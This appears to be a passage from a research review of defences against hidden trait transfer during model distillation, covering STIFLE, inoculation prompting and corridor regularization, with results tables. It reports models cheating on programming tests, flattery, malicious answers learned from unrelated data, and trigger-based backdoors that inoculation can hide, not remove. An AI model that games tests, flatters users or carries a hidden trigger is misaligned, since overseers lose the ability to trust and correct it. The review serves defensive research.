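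This result doesn't show that the early layers are unimportant, because the student may have stored the preference elsewhere. The frozen layers may also be useful for the task. On the present evidence, freezing layers is a poor substitute for a KL penalty.

### STIFLE and traits that show everywhere

Liminal training may block a trait without revealing what it was. STIFLE, which Egan and colleagues designed to identify the trait as well, compares copies of the student trained on different tasks. It relies on the trait being more consistent across tasks than any skill is. For a direction $v$ in the space of weights, they define its inconsistency as

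$$\rho(v) = \frac{\text{variance of the movement along }v}{(\text{average movement along }v)^2},$$

with both quantities taken across the copies. Suppose the trait's inconsistency is at most $\rho_T$ and every shared skill's is at least $\rho_C$. They prove that the share of the estimated direction (measured by squared length) that points away from the trait is then at most about $(\rho_T/\rho_C)^2$. In the previous section's invented example, the inconsistency is 0.01 for the trait and 0.25 for the skill, so the bound is 0.16%. If the trait varied as much as the skill, the bound would be 100%, which is no guarantee at all.

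The proof also assumes that the trait's strength isn't correlated with any skill, and that task-specific changes roughly cancel out when averaged. Using a wide variety of tasks makes both assumptions more plausible but requires more training runs.

Once the experimenter has an estimated direction $\hat u$ of length 1, they can remove it from a student whose weights changed by $\Delta$:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \Delta - \alpha\,(\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u.$$

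At $\alpha=1$, the student keeps none of its movement along $\hat u$. The values that worked in the tests lay between 0 and 1. Choosing one requires a test for the trait, so the experimenter must first identify the trait by exaggerating it. At values between about 5 and 8, the student named the teacher's animal even when asked for its least favourite, which again suggests a tendency to mention the animal rather than a liking for it.

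Even in these experiments, traits did not transfer consistently across tasks. When teachers continued lists of people's names, all nine animal preferences transferred strongly. When they summarised news stories, students of the teacher that preferred whales chose whales nearly 100% of the time, but the preference for giraffes did not transfer. In the examples the researchers highlight, which involve owls and butterflies, STIFLE worked despite this inconsistency.

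Egan and colleagues argue that missing an inconsistent trait does little harm, because the student won't show it reliably either. That is reasonable for a general preference but less so for a trait that depends on the situation. For example, if a set of tasks includes no dated documents, STIFLE might find no consistent sign of Gemini's tendency to question the date, yet the student could still show that tendency when a user supplies a dated document.

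### Inoculation prompting

An experimenter who can describe the trait can ask for it in the prompt during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a system prompt such as "You always speak in Spanish" to each training example and leave the responses unchanged. They then train as usual and remove the prompt before using the model.

Their simplest experiment used maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both habits from ordinary training. When the training data included a prompt asking for Spanish, it answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompt asked for capitals, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The Spanish prompt also made GPT-4.1 use capitals less often than it did after ordinary training, a side effect that did not occur in Qwen2.5-7B.

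Experimenters can also add the prompt to only part of the data. In a mixture of Spanish and French answers, Tan and colleagues added the Spanish prompt only to the Spanish half, and the model learned to answer in French. An experimenter who suspects one of several teachers could add a prompt only to that teacher's data.

The researchers argue that inoculation works because the prompt makes the trait less surprising. If the prompt already leads the student to write Spanish, the student can fit the Spanish answers without becoming more inclined to write Spanish in general. The owl experiments are an extreme case because the teacher is the student's original model with a hidden prompt. As in the formula behind SALVE, the average loss on unfiltered answers is then a constant plus the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution and the student's. If the student trains with the hidden prompt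 itself, the divergence is zero before training begins, so on average the student has nothing to learn from the data. With a neutral prompt, the student can reduce the loss only by learning to act as if it had the hidden prompt. A roughly accurate prompt removes part of the divergence before training. When a stronger model writes the data, the prompt doesn't give the student that model's skills, so the student can still learn them.

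Another experiment supports the idea that the prompt works by bringing out the trait. Tan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to write in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capital letters when told "You are Alice", then used these sentences as inoculation prompts. "You are Bob" worked about as well as directly asking for Spanish, but "You are Alice" was less effective than asking for capital letters.

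In a separate paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on unwanted behaviours such as flattery and cheating on programming tests. For cheating, they added an instruction to write code that passed the given tests but failed on other inputs. Across four settings, the method reduced the unwanted behaviour without substantially reducing what the model learned about the task. Prompts that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training worked better during training. An experimenter can therefore choose a prompt with little compute by trying several on the untrained student and using the one that brings out the trait most strongly.

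Inoculation is the only safeguard here with substantial evidence that it reduces broad misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on examples of cheating, and on answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three datasets made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, probably because the prompt described malice rather than that behaviour. The method also worked on Qwen2.5-32B. The evidence that it stops subliminal learning is weaker, and the researchers describe it only as "signs of life".

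### The prompt must name the trait

Vague or irrelevant prompts did not protect the model. In the insecure-code experiment, telling the model in the prompt that its code often had subtle errors worked, but a similar prompt with no mention of errors failed. Small changes in wording also mattered, as prompts that mentioned malice worked better than those that mentioned only evil.

To prevent a backdoor, the inoculation prompt had to mention that the behaviour depended on a trigger. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 insecure programs, whose prompts contained a special marker, with 6,000 secure ones. Telling the model that it was malicious only when the user's message contained "an unusual token" largely prevented the backdoor from working, even though the prompt didn't identify the token. Telling the model that it was malicious, without mentioning a trigger, was much less effective.

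Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, likewise found that inoculation works when the prompt names the trait precisely. To identify the traits to name, developers can train a first student without protection, test it for unwanted traits, and train a second student with a prompt describing the traits found. But this method finds only the traits that someone tests for. SALVE, which recovers a teacher's hidden prompt from its data, could in principle suggest an inoculation prompt without such tests, at least if the trait came from a single prompt.

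Inoculation can also hide a trait instead of preventing it. Tan and colleagues found that system prompts about writing code, none of which asked for malice, could still bring out misaligned answers from inoculated models. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment and found misaligned answers under several system prompts, including a benign one. It also notes that results from testing the model with the inoculation prompt itself are hard to interpret, because that prompt explicitly asks for malice.

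This is the same risk as in the German experiment, where a student learned from clean data to show its trait only when a question mentioned Michael. Inoculation deliberately ties the trait to a prompt, and other prompts may be similar enough to trigger it. An experimenter should test an inoculated student under various system prompts, especially ones related to the training task. Tan and colleagues tested only SFT, but they cite evidence that a related technique, recontextualization, can reduce cheating in reinforcement learning.

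### Corridor regularization

Corridor regularization needs more preparation than inoculation but leaves the training prompts unchanged. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* describes the method, which works in four steps:

1. The experimenter writes questions about the trait, with some answers that show it and some that don't.
2. The original model scores each answer under prompts that describe the trait and under neutral prompts. The experimenter combines these log-probabilities into one number that separates the two kinds of prompt.
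3. Every five training steps, the experimenter measures how far this number has moved in the student, which has no trait prompt.
4. A penalty applies if it has moved outside a narrow band, the corridor.

If $\delta$ is the movement and $h$ is half the width of the corridor, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\Big[\max(0,\delta-h)^2+\max(0,-h-\delta)^2\Big].$$

Inside the corridor, the student trains normally. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.05 and $h$ to one standard error of the original model's score, estimated from the variation between questions.

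They tested the method with number lists from teachers that started from the same model as the student. The table shows how often, on average over three runs, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned the teacher's animal, or gave malicious answers after training on a malicious teacher's numbers.

| Trait | Before training | Ordinary training | With the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Cat | 1.7% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
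| Dog | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% |
| Tiger | 7.9% | 16.1% | 2.2% |
| Whale | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% |
| Malicious answers | 0.0% | 29.6% | 6.5% |

The drop in malicious answers is important because few tests of these safeguards involve a harmful trait passed on through unrelated data. The results of ordinary training varied widely between runs, especially for tigers, so the exact reductions are uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B adds little evidence because only its preference for owls clearly rose in ordinary training, to 17.8%, which the corridor reduced to 0.6%. The corridor also lowered Llama's accuracy on the number task by about four points for all five animals, including those whose preferences hadn't transferred.

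On Qwen, the corridor left accuracy on the number task at 99.9%, while a constant KL penalty strong enough to cut malicious answers to 3.6% reduced accuracy to 87.6%. A weaker constant penalty gave 9.9% malicious answers and 91.1% accuracy. Accuracy here means reproducing the number lists from the training data. Those numbers were arbitrary, so a student that reproduces them less exactly hasn't lost a useful skill. The comparison also didn't include a penalty that weakens during training, so it doesn't show whether the corridor is better than liminal training.

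The corridor can cover more than one known trait. When a teacher had an owl preference and also gave malicious answers, ordinary training produced a student that mentioned owls 21.3% of the time and gave malicious answers 43.1%. With a penalty for each trait, the rates fell to 1.7% and 0%.

The experimenter may not need to identify the trait exactly. In a separate set of runs, the corridor reduced mentions of owls from 15.4% to 2.0%. Limiting movement in an unrelated direction left the rate at 13.0%, as expected. But a corridor built from the same questions with the animal labels shuffled reduced the rate to 2.6%. Holding the student's answers about animals roughly in place may have been enough, whichever animal the teacher loved. If so, an experimenter worried about political bias, for example, could write questions about politics in general without predicting the teacher's position. The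 researchers haven't tested the method that way, and they warn that in a longer run the student might acquire the trait through changes the questions don't measure.
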